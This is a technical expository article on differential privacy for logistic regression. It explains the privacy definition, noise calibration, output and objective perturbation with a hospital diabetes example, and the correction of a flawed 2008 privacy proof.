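# Differential privacy for logistic regression: predictive accuracy against privacy loss

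## Logistic regression, privacy loss and the definition of differential privacy

Logistic regression is a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of measurements. Doctors, lenders and social scientists use it widely, partly because the result is easy to publish, with one number, or weight, per measurement. The weights are calculated from people's records, and under some conditions a reader can use them to infer information about a particular person. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn in this way. A data holder meets the limit by adding random noise of a calculated size, either to the finished weights or during training, which makes the predictions less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of people, the number of measurements and the strictness of the limit.

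### The model and its two losses

Suppose a hospital has the records of n past patients and wants to predict who will develop diabetes within five years. For each patient it holds d features, here three: age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The hospital rescales them so that zero is a typical value and so that the whole list, treated as a vector x, has length at most 1. The label y is +1 for a patient who developed diabetes and −1 for one who did not. Training produces a weight vector w with one entry per feature. For a new patient the model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and turns the score into a probability:

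P(y = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

If w = (1, 0.5, 3), a patient with x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 92%. A patient with x = (−0.4, 0.2, −0.3) scores −1.2, or about 23%. A score of zero means 50%, so the model predicts diabetes if w·x is positive and no diabetes if it is negative. If the hospital wants the dividing line somewhere else, it can add a feature that has the same value for every patient. The weight on that feature then acts as an intercept.

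Training needs a measure of how badly a given w fits the past patients. The usual one is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), with the natural logarithm. The product y w·x, the margin, is positive when the score has the right sign, and it grows with the model's confidence. If the first patient above did develop diabetes, the loss is 0.08. If not, it is 2.58. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, train the model by minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on large weights:

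J(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (Λ/2)‖w‖²

Regularization with strength Λ is meant to reduce overfitting. It also limits how far one patient's data can move the fitted weights, and the first private training methods rely on this limit. The logistic loss helps limit this movement too, because its slope is never steeper than 1, so when x has length at most 1, the gradient of one patient's loss with respect to the weights also has length at most 1.

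The hospital cares more about how often the model is wrong than about its logistic loss. The misclassification loss is the probability that the sign of w·x differs from the true label on a new case. It is hard to minimize directly because it jumps as w changes, so training minimizes the smooth logistic loss instead.

With a base-2 logarithm, the logistic loss is an upper bound on the misclassification loss, as textbook accounts often say. The bound fails with the natural logarithm. At a margin of zero, where the model gives both classes equal probability and an error counts as 1, the natural-log loss is log 2, about 0.69, and it stays below 1 for wrong predictions with margins down to about −0.54. The base-2 loss is exactly 1 at zero margin. It equals the natural-log loss divided by log 2, so the misclassification loss is at most the natural-log loss divided by log 2.

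Even the corrected bound is loose. With an average logistic loss of 0.45, it allows up to 65% of cases to be misclassified, which is worse than tossing a coin. Doubling every weight also changes the logistic loss without changing any decision. Proved error bounds for private training usually concern the logistic loss, so a hospital can learn rather little from them about its actual error rate and has to look at measurements instead.

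### What exact weights give away

Removing names from a dataset does not make it safe. Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, recount how researchers merged a supposedly anonymous health database with a voter registry and found the records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Publishing only aggregates is not always enough either, because an attacker could infer from public, aggregated genetic data whether a given person had taken part in a genome study.

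Regression weights are aggregates too, and Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, worked out what they reveal in the worst case. Their observer knows the training method and every record but one. If the observer also knows the last patient's age, blood pressure and glucose, and lacks only the diagnosis, they can easily find it by training the model twice, once with y = +1 and once with y = −1, and checking which result matches the published weights.

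In fact the observer does not need any guesses. At the minimum of J the slope is zero in every direction, so the pulls of all the patients exactly balance the penalty. Solving for the one unknown patient gives

y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)) = nΛw − Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the n − 1 known patients. The observer can compute everything on the right. The left side is the unknown x times a single unknown number, which is positive if the patient had diabetes and negative otherwise. If the model has a constant feature, the observer already knows that entry of x, reads the unknown number off it, and divides to get the rest of the record. This requires the hospital to have trained all the way to the minimum and to have published enough digits. It does not require a bad model: Balle and colleagues point out that whether the model overfits plays no role.

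Hardly anyone knows n − 1 of the n records, and Balle and colleagues call their observer unrealistic. Such an observer is still worth studying because a defence that works against it also works against anyone who knows less.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a paper whose first version dates from 2006, proposed the defence that became standard. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Let M be a training method that uses some randomness, so that running it twice on the same data can give different weights. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

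P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Since D and D′ can swap places, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The probabilities come from the method's noise, not from assumptions about patients. The inequality must hold for all possible datasets, including unrealistic ones.

Exact training fails this test for every ε, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note. It produces one weight vector with certainty on D and generally a different one on D′, so the ratio of the probabilities is infinite.

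The meaning of "differ in one person's record" varies between papers. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace one record with another and keep n fixed, while the later version of the Dwork paper adds or removes a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε in the add-or-remove sense is only a guarantee of 2ε in the replacement sense. This factor of two matters when comparing values of ε across papers. Replacement is the natural choice for the hospital's objective, which divides by a fixed n.

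A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0. A positive δ lets the data holder use Gaussian noise, which has fewer extreme values than the noise that pure privacy requires, but δ has to be very small. Ji and colleagues explain why with a method that publishes each person's full record with probability δ and does nothing else. This method satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet it publishes nδ records on average from a dataset of n people. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.001, that is ten complete medical files. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n.

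People often read (ε, δ) as "the ε bound holds except with probability δ". Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, warn that this is wrong, though the error is small. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, prove that for any ε′ larger than ε, the bound with ε′ fails with probability at most δ(1 + e^−ε′)/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the popular reading becomes correct if ε is raised to 1.1 and δ to 0.00014.

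### What a budget of 0.1, 1 or 10 allows

ε limits how much seeing the weights can change an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer knows every record but the last and is weighing whether that person has diabetes. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the weights are the earlier odds times the ratio of the probabilities of those weights under the two possibilities. Differential privacy keeps that ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. The same calculation applies to whether a person is in the data at all, and for that question Kazan and colleagues prove that the limit on belief is equivalent to pure ε-differential privacy.

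| Privacy budget ε | Odds change by a factor of at most | A 50% suspicion can move to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | between 47.5% and 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | between 27% and 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | anywhere from 0.005% to 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer learns almost nothing. At ε = 1 the observer may learn something, but not enough to be confident in it. At ε = 10 the guarantee gives effectively no protection against this observer. Protection weakens quickly between 1 and 10. The blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that ε = 5 already lets a 10% suspicion grow to 94%.

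These are upper bounds, and a real observer will often fall well short of them. In simulations with Gaussian noise, Sørensen and colleagues found that belief exceeded its bound several orders of magnitude less often than their theoretical limit allows. In experiments on image classifiers, Balle and colleagues found that privacy budgets much too large to hide whether a record was in the data could still stop their best attack from reconstructing it. A large ε may therefore give some protection in practice, but the definition doesn't measure how much.

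Differential privacy does not stop people from learning about the population, whatever the value of ε. Dwork and colleagues imagine an observer who knows that Alice smokes. A private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. Alice may not welcome this, but the observer would have reached the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy limits only the difference her record makes. *On the `Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) formalizes this guarantee in a theorem that holds for observers with any outside knowledge.

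### Sensitivity, post-processing and composition

The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the published quantity, which is the largest change in it between neighbouring datasets. If the hospital publishes the number of patients with diabetes, replacing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. For a vector such as w, the change is measured as a distance. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding Laplace noise, which has density proportional to exp(−ε|noise| / sensitivity), makes a single number ε-differentially private. This works because changing one record shifts the true answer by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10. The noise does not grow with n, so an error of 10 matters little for a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

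Post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Once the hospital has published private weights, anyone may round them, use them to score new patients, or flag everyone with a predicted probability above 30% instead of 50%, because none of these steps uses the original records again. Choosing the 30% cut-off by checking which one works best on the training patients requires extra privacy budget, because it is a new use of their data.

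When a data holder uses the same records repeatedly, the privacy budgets add up, which is called composition. Suppose the hospital releases a diabetes model and then a heart disease model, each with ε = 0.5 and trained on the same patients with fresh noise. The probability of any pair of outputs is the product of two probabilities. Each can change by at most a factor of e^0.5, so the product can change by at most a factor of e^1, and the total budget is 1. If each model instead uses patients from a different clinic, no record is used twice and the total stays at 0.5, as long as the split between clinics does not depend on private data.

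Adding up the ε values of a long sequence of releases gives a higher bound on the total privacy loss than necessary. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, but a tighter rule that Kazan and colleagues list gives about 5.9 if δ = 0.00001 is allowed. Methods that add noise at each of many training steps need rules of this kind.

### Two standing assumptions

The first assumption is that every feature vector has length at most 1. Without a cap, one patient with an extreme glucose reading could influence the weights without limit, and no finite amount of noise would hide that patient's influence. The bounds used for scaling must not come from the private data. If the hospital divides every record by the length of the longest one, changing that record can change all n scaled records, and a calculation that allows for only one changed record is no longer valid. Ji and colleagues describe a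 related problem in which the amount of noise depends on the dataset, so the size of the error can reveal which dataset was used.

The safe procedure is to fix limits beforehand from general medical knowledge, scale the data by them, and then shorten any vector still longer than 1. Shortening one patient's vector depends only on that patient's record. Both tight and generous limits reduce accuracy, because tight limits distort unusual patients' values and generous ones shrink ordinary patients' values towards zero, where the same noise has a larger effect. The software package *DPpack* (2023), which implements private logistic regression in R, produces weights for the scaled data. Converting them back to years and millimetres of mercury is post-processing, as long as the limits were public.

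The second assumption is that a trusted party, here the hospital, holds the raw records and adds the noise. This is the central model. In the local model, which *Classification under local differential privacy* (2019) studies, each person randomizes their own record before anyone else sees it. Ted gives the classic example of a survey on illegal drug use. Each participant tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again and says yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25%, a ratio of 3, which makes ε about 1.1. Nobody has to trust the surveyor, but every answer carries its own noise, whereas a trusted hospital adds noise only once, to the total. Patients in the central model have to rely on the hospital's ordinary security, because differential privacy covers what the hospital publishes and doesn't stop a thief from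 copying the database. They also all get the same ε, whatever each would have chosen; later versions give each person a separate budget.

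## Adding noise to the finished weights, 2006 to 2008

The simplest way for the hospital to protect its patients is to train the model as usual and add random noise to the weights before publishing them. Dwork and colleagues called this kind of method output perturbation, in contrast to input perturbation, which alters the records and computes the answer from the altered ones. Both ideas existed before 2006, but computer scientists had lost interest in them for a time, apparently because of their known weaknesses. Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant revived that interest in 2000 with a method for recovering the overall distribution of the data from altered records. The 2006 work added the rule that the noise should have a scale of sensitivity divided by ε.

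The rule is easy to apply to a count of patients. It is harder to apply to regression weights, because no formula produces them. A computer searches for the weights that minimize the training objective J, and it is not obvious how much those weights can change when one patient's record changes. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, found a limit on that change, which let them use the rule to make logistic regression private.

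### How far one patient can move the weights

Suppose the hospital trains on dataset D and gets w. It then replaces the last patient's record with someone else's, trains on the new dataset D′ and gets w′. The two objectives, J and J′, have the same penalty and share n − 1 of their n loss terms.

Each patient contributes −y x / (n(1 + exp(y w·x))) to the gradient of the objective, and this vector is shorter than 1/n. Replacing one patient removes one such vector and adds another, so the gradients of J and J′ differ by at most 2/n at any point. The gradient of J′ is zero at w′ because w′ minimizes J′, so the gradient of J at w′ has length at most 2/n.

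That gradient would have to be long if w′ were far from w. The penalty (Λ/2)‖w‖² has gradient Λw, which changes by Λ for every unit of distance. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases along a straight line, so it can add to this change but cannot cancel it. Since the gradient of J is zero at w, its length at w′ is at least Λ‖w′ − w‖. Putting the two limits together gives

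Λ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2/n, and so ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2/(nΛ).

These steps follow the proof in Chaudhuri and colleagues' longer paper. The proof requires only a convex loss, a limit on each person's gradient and the penalty, so it is still used. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the same proof for records whose gradients have length at most RC, where the limit on how far one record can move the weights becomes 2RC/(nΛ).

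### The algorithm and why it is private

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's algorithm has three steps:

1. Minimize J in the ordinary way to get the weights w.
2. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−nΛε‖b‖/2). To do this, draw its length from a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale 2/(nΛε), and pick its direction at random, with all directions equally likely.
3. Publish w + b.

The noise vector has density proportional to exp(−nΛεr/2), where r is its length. The surface area of a sphere of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^(d−1), so the length has density proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−nΛεr/2). This is a Gamma distribution with mean 2d/(nΛε).

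The privacy proof takes a few lines. Suppose the hospital publishes some vector v. If the data were D, the noise must have been v − w, and if they were D′, it must have been v − w′. The ratio of the two densities is

exp((nΛε/2) · (‖v − w′‖ − ‖v − w‖)).

By the triangle inequality, the distances from v to w and from v to w′ differ by at most the distance between w and w′, which is at most 2/(nΛ). The ratio is therefore at most exp((nΛε/2) · 2/(nΛ)) = e^ε. This holds for every v, so the algorithm is ε-differentially private with δ = 0.

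The standard recipe of Dwork and colleagues adds separate Laplace noise to each number in the answer and measures sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes. They also extended the recipe to other measures of distance, and the 2008 algorithm uses straight-line distance. With d features, the sum of the absolute changes can be √d times the straight-line distance, and with ten features the separate Laplace draws would make the noise vector about a third longer.

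### A hospital with 10,000 patients

With n = 10,000 patients, d = 10 features, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, replacing one patient can move the weights by at most 2/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02. The noise has a mean length of 10 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.2, and 95% of draws are shorter than about 0.31. If the exact weights have length 2, the noise is usually about a tenth as long.

The weights move by nearly the worst-case limit of 0.02 only if the loss gradients of the old and new patients have almost the maximum length and point in opposite directions, and the losses of the other 9,999 patients add almost nothing to the curvature of the objective. If the patients' vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly in all directions, the losses contribute about twice as much curvature as the penalty, and swapping one typical patient for another moves the weights by only about 0.002.

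The hospital can't use noise ten times smaller, because the guarantee must also hold for unusual datasets. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni mention a refinement called smoothed sensitivity, which adapts the noise to the dataset while preserving privacy, but it is hard to compute for many functions.

### From noise to changed predictions

Since doubling all the weights changes no prediction, only the direction of w matters, and the noise does harm only by turning that direction.

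Let θ be the angle between the exact weights w and the published weights w + b. The two models disagree about a patient when the patient's vector x lies on the positive side of one dividing plane and the negative side of the other. Projected onto the two-dimensional plane that contains w and w + b, these patients' vectors fall in two opposite wedges, each with angle θ. If all patients' vectors are spread evenly in direction, the share of changed predictions is 2θ/2π = θ/π.

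In ten dimensions, a random direction is usually close to perpendicular to any given one, so the noise is usually close to perpendicular to the weights w. At ε = 1, the noise has length about 0.2 and w has length 2, so the tangent of the angle between the original and noisy weights is about 0.1. The angle is a little over 5 degrees, and about 3% of predictions change. At ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times longer, about as long as w. If it is perpendicular to w, the direction turns by 45 degrees and a quarter of the predictions change. Averaging over the noise's random length and direction gives slightly less than a quarter.

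| Privacy budget ε | Mean noise length | Average angle turned | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.5° | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5° | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 11° | 6% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 43° | 24% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 84° | 47% |

As ε shrinks further, the noise becomes much larger than the weights and the published direction becomes random. A random direction is as likely to point towards w as away from it, so on average half the predictions change. The model is then no better than tossing a coin, and it may be worse than using no model. If 10% of patients develop diabetes, a doctor who predicts "no" for everyone is wrong 10% of the time, while a coin toss is wrong half the time.

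As the noise grows, predictions change first for patients near the dividing plane. The noise changes a patient's score from w·x to w·x + b·x, and b·x can't exceed the length of b in absolute value, because x has length at most 1. With noise of length 0.2, a prediction can change only if the exact score is between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability between 45% and 55%. With noise of length 2, the range is 12% to 88%. That covers every patient in the example, because weights of length 2 can't produce a score outside −2 to 2.

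The noise can do less damage than the table suggests, because a changed prediction may correct a mistake by the exact model. Near the dividing plane, the exact model is wrong almost half the time. Suppose the exact weights of length 2 give the true probabilities. This model misclassifies about 38% of patients even without noise. At ε = 1, noise changes 3% of predictions but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error. At ε = 0.1, it changes 24% of predictions and raises the error to about 41%. Noise can add at most the share of changed predictions to the misclassification loss, and it adds that much if the exact model makes no mistakes.

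Chaudhuri and Monteleoni tested output perturbation on artificial data that fits the assumption of evenly spread directions. They drew 17,500 points from the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions and labelled them with a plane through the centre. In one version they left a narrow gap around the plane. Ordinary logistic regression with Λ = 0.01 made practically no errors on this data, while output perturbation misclassified 29.6% of points. In the other version they flipped labels near the plane with probability 0.2, and the error rate was 5.3% for ordinary logistic regression and 32.6% for output perturbation.

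They give no ε for these figures, though their learning curves on the same data use 0.1. For the data with the gap, minimizing J should give weights of length about 4.5, and the angle calculation then predicts an error under 10% if training used four fifths of the points. The published figures may come from a smaller ε or a smaller training set, but they support the general pattern that output perturbation came close to chance at very small ε.

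Real patients are not spread evenly, so the share of changed predictions can differ from θ/π. It is lower if most patients are clearly healthy or clearly ill. It can be higher if the records resemble each other. For example, when the model has a constant feature to provide an intercept, noise in that feature's weight shifts every patient's score by the same amount, which can move many similar patients across the decision boundary.

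The angle also does not measure the error in the predicted probabilities. Noise at right angles to the weights lengthens the published vector, typically from 2 to about 2.9 at ε = 0.1. The model's scores are then more extreme as well as less accurate, which raises the logistic loss further. The table therefore understates the loss of accuracy for a hospital that uses the probabilities rather than only the yes-or-no predictions.

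### Choosing Λ

Stronger regularization reduces the noise, as Chaudhuri and Monteleoni pointed out. At ε = 1, raising Λ from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the mean length of the hospital's noise to 0.1, while lowering Λ to 0.0001 increases it to 20. A model with ten features and 10,000 patients might work well without privacy at so weak a penalty, but output perturbation at ε = 1 would make it nearly useless unless the exact weight vector were very long.

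The benefit has a limit, since a stronger penalty also shortens the weights, and the angle depends on the length of the noise relative to them. When Λ is very large, the weights are close to zero, every patient's loss has a slope of about one half, and the minimum lies near

w ≈ (average of y x) / (2Λ).

When Λ is large, the weights and the noise are both roughly proportional to 1/Λ. The ratio of noise to weights therefore approaches 4d / (nε‖average of y x‖), and raising Λ further barely reduces it.

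Heavy regularization also makes the model cruder. Its direction is the average of y x, which ignores how features overlap. If two of the hospital's ten features are nearly identical blood glucose readings, ordinary logistic regression shares the weight between them, while the heavily regularized model counts the same information twice. More patients or a larger ε won't remove this bias. The best Λ for private training is therefore usually larger than the best Λ without privacy, but not as large as possible.

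The proven bounds show the same trade-off. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni prove that, except with a small probability q, noise raises the training objective by at most

2d²(1 + Λ) log²(d/q) / (Λ²n²ε²).

The bound is very poor for weak penalties because it has Λ² in the denominator. This was a reason for their second algorithm, which adds the noise to the training objective instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues later replaced 1 + Λ with 1/4 + Λ, because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4.

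Even the improved bound is pessimistic. For the hospital at ε = 1, with q = 5%, it allows an increase of about 0.15, which is large next to 0.69, the logistic loss of a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%. The average increase is below 0.006. Most of the gap arises because the proof uses a simple limit of about 1.06 on the length of the noise, while 95% of draws are shorter than 0.31.

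### More patients, and how to pick Λ safely

With Λ fixed, the noise is proportional to d/(nε), so a hospital can offset a smaller ε by training on more patients. A model trained on 100,000 patients at ε = 0.1 has the same amount of noise as one trained on 10,000 at ε = 1. Adding features increases the noise. With 100 features instead of ten, the noise at ε = 1 would have length 2.

The gain from more patients is smaller if the hospital reduces the penalty as its data grow, which is normal practice because larger datasets need less protection against overfitting. If Λ = 1/n, the sensitivity is 2 for any dataset size, so additional patients don't reduce the noise at all.

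Chaudhuri and colleagues take this into account in a bound on the number of people needed. Let w₀ be any weight vector the hospital would like to match, and let g be the excess in expected logistic loss that it will accept. They set Λ = g/‖w₀‖² and show that, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, n has to exceed the largest of

‖w₀‖²/g², d‖w₀‖/(gε) and d‖w₀‖²/(g^(3/2) ε).

The expression without ε is the number of people that ordinary training needs. The other two come from the privacy requirement, and both double when ε is halved. As g shrinks, 1/g² grows faster than 1/g^(3/2), so at a fixed ε and d, a large enough dataset makes the error added by privacy small compared with ordinary sampling error. The result concerns logistic loss and has an unspecified constant, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether 10,000 patients are enough.

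The privacy guarantee assumes that Λ was fixed without looking at the private records. In practice, people train with several values and keep the one that predicts best. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that this can break the guarantee, because the chosen value depends on those records. One remedy is to choose Λ using a smaller public dataset from the same population.

If there is no such dataset, they propose splitting the private records into equal parts. The hospital trains one private model per candidate Λ, each on its own part, and counts each model's mistakes on a held-out part. It then picks a model at random, with probabilities that strongly favour those with fewer mistakes. The total budget stays at ε because each record is used in only one step. However, each model trains on far fewer patients. With five candidates, each would train on a sixth of the 10,000, and the noise would be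 six times as long. For Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, its mean length would be 1.2, and about 17% of predictions would change instead of 3%.

### Output perturbation in 2025

The method remains in use because it needs no change to the training software. Recent work has mostly altered the shape of the noise. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) compared a new kind of noise with Gaussian noise on logistic regression, running each setting ten times. The new noise gave higher test accuracy at every privacy level tried, and accuracy varied less from run to run.

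Logistic regression can also be one step in a longer analysis. *PrivATE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates average treatment effects, meaning how much a treatment such as a drug changes an outcome on average, from records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. It first fits a logistic regression that uses a patient's other features to predict whether the patient received the treatment. It then matches treated and untreated patients with similar predicted probabilities of treatment and compares their outcomes.

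When the whole record is private, they add Laplace noise to the trained weights. The sensitivity of the weights is 2d/(nΛ), which is d times the limit derived above. One factor of √d comes from letting each feature range from 0 to 1, so that a patient's vector can be as long as √d. The other comes from measuring the change in the weights as a sum of absolute changes.

Yuan and colleagues allocate 5% of the total privacy budget to the weights, 5% to the predicted probabilities, 70% to the record of who was treated, and 20% to the outcomes. Across four datasets with 445 to 4,802 records, they report smaller errors than five competing methods at total budgets from 0.5 to 4.

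This is weak evidence for output perturbation itself. At a total budget of 1, the weights get ε = 0.05. With ten features, Λ = 0.01 and the largest of the four datasets, the Laplace noise on each weight would have a scale of about 8, far larger than a typical weight. The noise on each predicted probability has a scale of 20, although probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The matching must therefore be close to random, and the accuracy of the final estimate probably comes from how they limit and add up the outcomes. When only the outcomes are private, they use the exact weights, because the regression doesn't use the outcomes, and their errors are lower.

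## Adding noise to the training objective, 2008 to 2011

Output perturbation has to add enough noise for the worst possible dataset, although real data, such as a hospital's patient records, usually constrain the weights much more tightly. In 2008, Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed a second algorithm, now known as objective perturbation, that adds the noise earlier, to the function that training minimizes. The noise then moves the weights far only where the data constrain them weakly. The 2008 privacy proof had a gap, which Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Anand Sarwate closed in 2011.

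### The algorithm

In its corrected form, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Set aside part of the budget and keep the rest, ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + c/(nΛ)). For logistic regression c = 1/4, the largest value that the second derivative of the logistic loss can take.
2. Draw a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2). Its length follows a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale 2/ε′, and its direction is random.
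3. Find the w that minimizes J(w) + (1/n) b·w, and publish it.

The 2008 version had no first step and used the whole ε to draw b.

The new term (1/n) b·w has the same slope everywhere, so it tilts the bowl-shaped objective J and shifts its lowest point. The tilted objective is as easy to minimize as the original, so training takes about as long.

For the hospital from the previous section, with n = 10,000, d = 10, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, nΛ is 100. The first step subtracts 2 log(1.0025), or about 0.005, from ε, leaving ε′ = 0.995. The noise vector b has a mean length of about 20, so after division by n the tilt has a slope of about 0.002.

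### The gap in the 2008 proof

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni argued that for any published w and any dataset, exactly one b would have produced that w. If the hospital replaces one patient, this b moves by at most 2, and the noise density at two points that close together differs by a factor of at most e^ε. They concluded that the probability of publishing w also changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and noted that the guarantee did not depend on the regularization strength.

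The last step is wrong because the density of w is not the density of the b that produced it. Training maps b to w, and it can compress a wide range of b values into a narrow range of w values, by an amount that depends on the data.

The effect is easy to see in an extreme case with one feature, 10,000 patients and a very weak penalty, Λ = 0.000001, so that nΛ = 0.01. If every patient has x = 0, the data carry no information about w, and the minimum lies at w = −100b. For w to land between −0.01 and 0.01, b has to fall in an interval of width 0.0002. If the last patient is replaced with one who has x = 1 and y = +1, the new patient's loss adds curvature of 1/4 near w = 0 to the 0.01 from the penalty, and the interval of suitable b values becomes 26 times as wide. The interval also moves from around b = 0 to around b = 1/2, where the noise density at ε = 1 is 0.78 times as high. The weight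 is therefore about 20 times as likely to land near zero with the new patient as without, but the definition allows a factor of at most 2.72.

So the 2008 theorem is false for weak penalties. At the hospital's settings the error would have been harmless, because the 2008 algorithm run at ε = 1 actually guarantees only ε = 1.005.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say that their 2011 paper corrects an error in the earlier arguments, and they thank Adam Smith, Dan Kifer and Abhradeep Guha Thakurta for helping to point it out. They don't describe the error, but the two proofs differ mainly by one factor, a ratio of determinants that accounts for the squeezing. The error had apparently gone unnoticed a year or so earlier. *An Analysis of the Chaudhuri and Monteleoni Algorithm*, a 2010 set of slides by Dwork, Gopalan, Smith and four others, studies how far the 2008 method moves the weights and presents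 the method as differentially private, without any condition on the penalty.

### The corrected proof

The 2011 proof starts from the same observation as the old one. At the minimum of the tilted objective the slope is zero in every direction, and solving for the noise gives

b = Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)) − nΛw.

So for a fixed dataset, each output w comes from exactly one noise value b. Each b also leads to exactly one w, because the penalty makes the objective strictly convex, which gives it a single minimum.

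When two quantities correspond in this way, the density of one is the density of the other times a stretching factor. With one feature, the factor is the slope of b as a function of w, as in the extreme case above. With d features it is the determinant of the matrix of slopes, which measures how much the map from w to b expands a small volume. Here that matrix is, up to sign,

A = nΛ I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

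where I is the identity matrix and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for patient i. Let b′ and A′ be the corresponding quantities for the neighbouring dataset D′. The ratio that differential privacy limits is then

density of w under D / density of w under D′ = (noise density at b / noise density at b′) × (det A / det A′).

Chaudhuri and colleagues bound the two factors separately.

The noise factor is bounded as it was in 2008. The formulas for b and b′ differ only in the replaced patient's term, which has length at most 1 in each, so b and b′ are at most 2 apart. The noise density is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), so the factor is at most e^ε′.

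The penalty makes A at least nΛ in every direction. Replacing a patient removes one term of the form p(1 − p)xxᵀ from A and adds another. Each term has size at most c = 1/4 and acts along a single direction, so the replacement multiplies the determinant by two factors, and the proof shows that their product is at most (1 + c/(nΛ))². The logarithm of this bound is 2 log(1 + c/(nΛ)), the amount the algorithm subtracts from ε in its first step. Adding it to ε′ gives ε, which completes the proof.

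The amount set aside is about twice what is needed. The two datasets share n − 1 patients, and adding any last patient to these multiplies the determinant by between 1 and 1 + c/(nΛ), so the ratio of the two determinants can't exceed 1 + c/(nΛ). *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) gives a guarantee that includes only the smaller privacy loss from this bound, which would be 0.0025 for the hospital. Other researchers tightened the rest of the privacy accounting in 2023.

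The part of the privacy budget set aside for the determinants matters when the penalty is weak. With Λ = 0.0001, the hospital's nΛ is 1, and the determinants use 0.45 of its budget of 1. With Λ = 0.00001, they would use 2.5, more than the whole budget. The algorithm then adds an extra penalty (Δ/2)‖w‖², with Δ just large enough that the determinants use ε/2, and draws b with the other half. In this case Δ raises the total penalty from 0.00001 to 0.000088. Privacy therefore does depend on regularization, and the algorithm strengthens the penalty when the hospital sets it too low.

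Objective perturbation also requires more of the loss function than output perturbation does, because its proof relies on the loss having bounded second derivatives. The logistic loss meets this condition. The hinge loss used in support vector machines, a related kind of classifier, has a kink, so Chaudhuri and colleagues had to replace it with a smoothed version.

The proof also requires the exact minimum. The formula for b holds only where the slope is exactly zero, but software stops when the slope is merely small. In output perturbation this error slightly increases the sensitivity, but here it breaks the one-to-one link the proof relies on. Until recently the usual remedy was to add a second, smaller amount of noise to the finished weights. Watkins and Arora prove that this is unnecessary for ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill, if it runs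 for enough steps. Their guarantee uses Gaussian noise, so it has δ > 0. The required number of steps is 2(Λ + 1/4)/Λ, which is 52 for the hospital, times a logarithm of the problem's size. The extra privacy loss from stopping short of the exact minimum shrinks geometrically with each further step.

### Why the weights usually move less

The tilt in objective perturbation has slope ‖b‖/n. By the argument that bounded the effect of one patient, it can move the minimum by at most ‖b‖/(nΛ). With ‖b‖ about 20 and nΛ = 100, that is about 0.2, the same as the noise in output perturbation, so this bound alone shows no advantage for the hospital.

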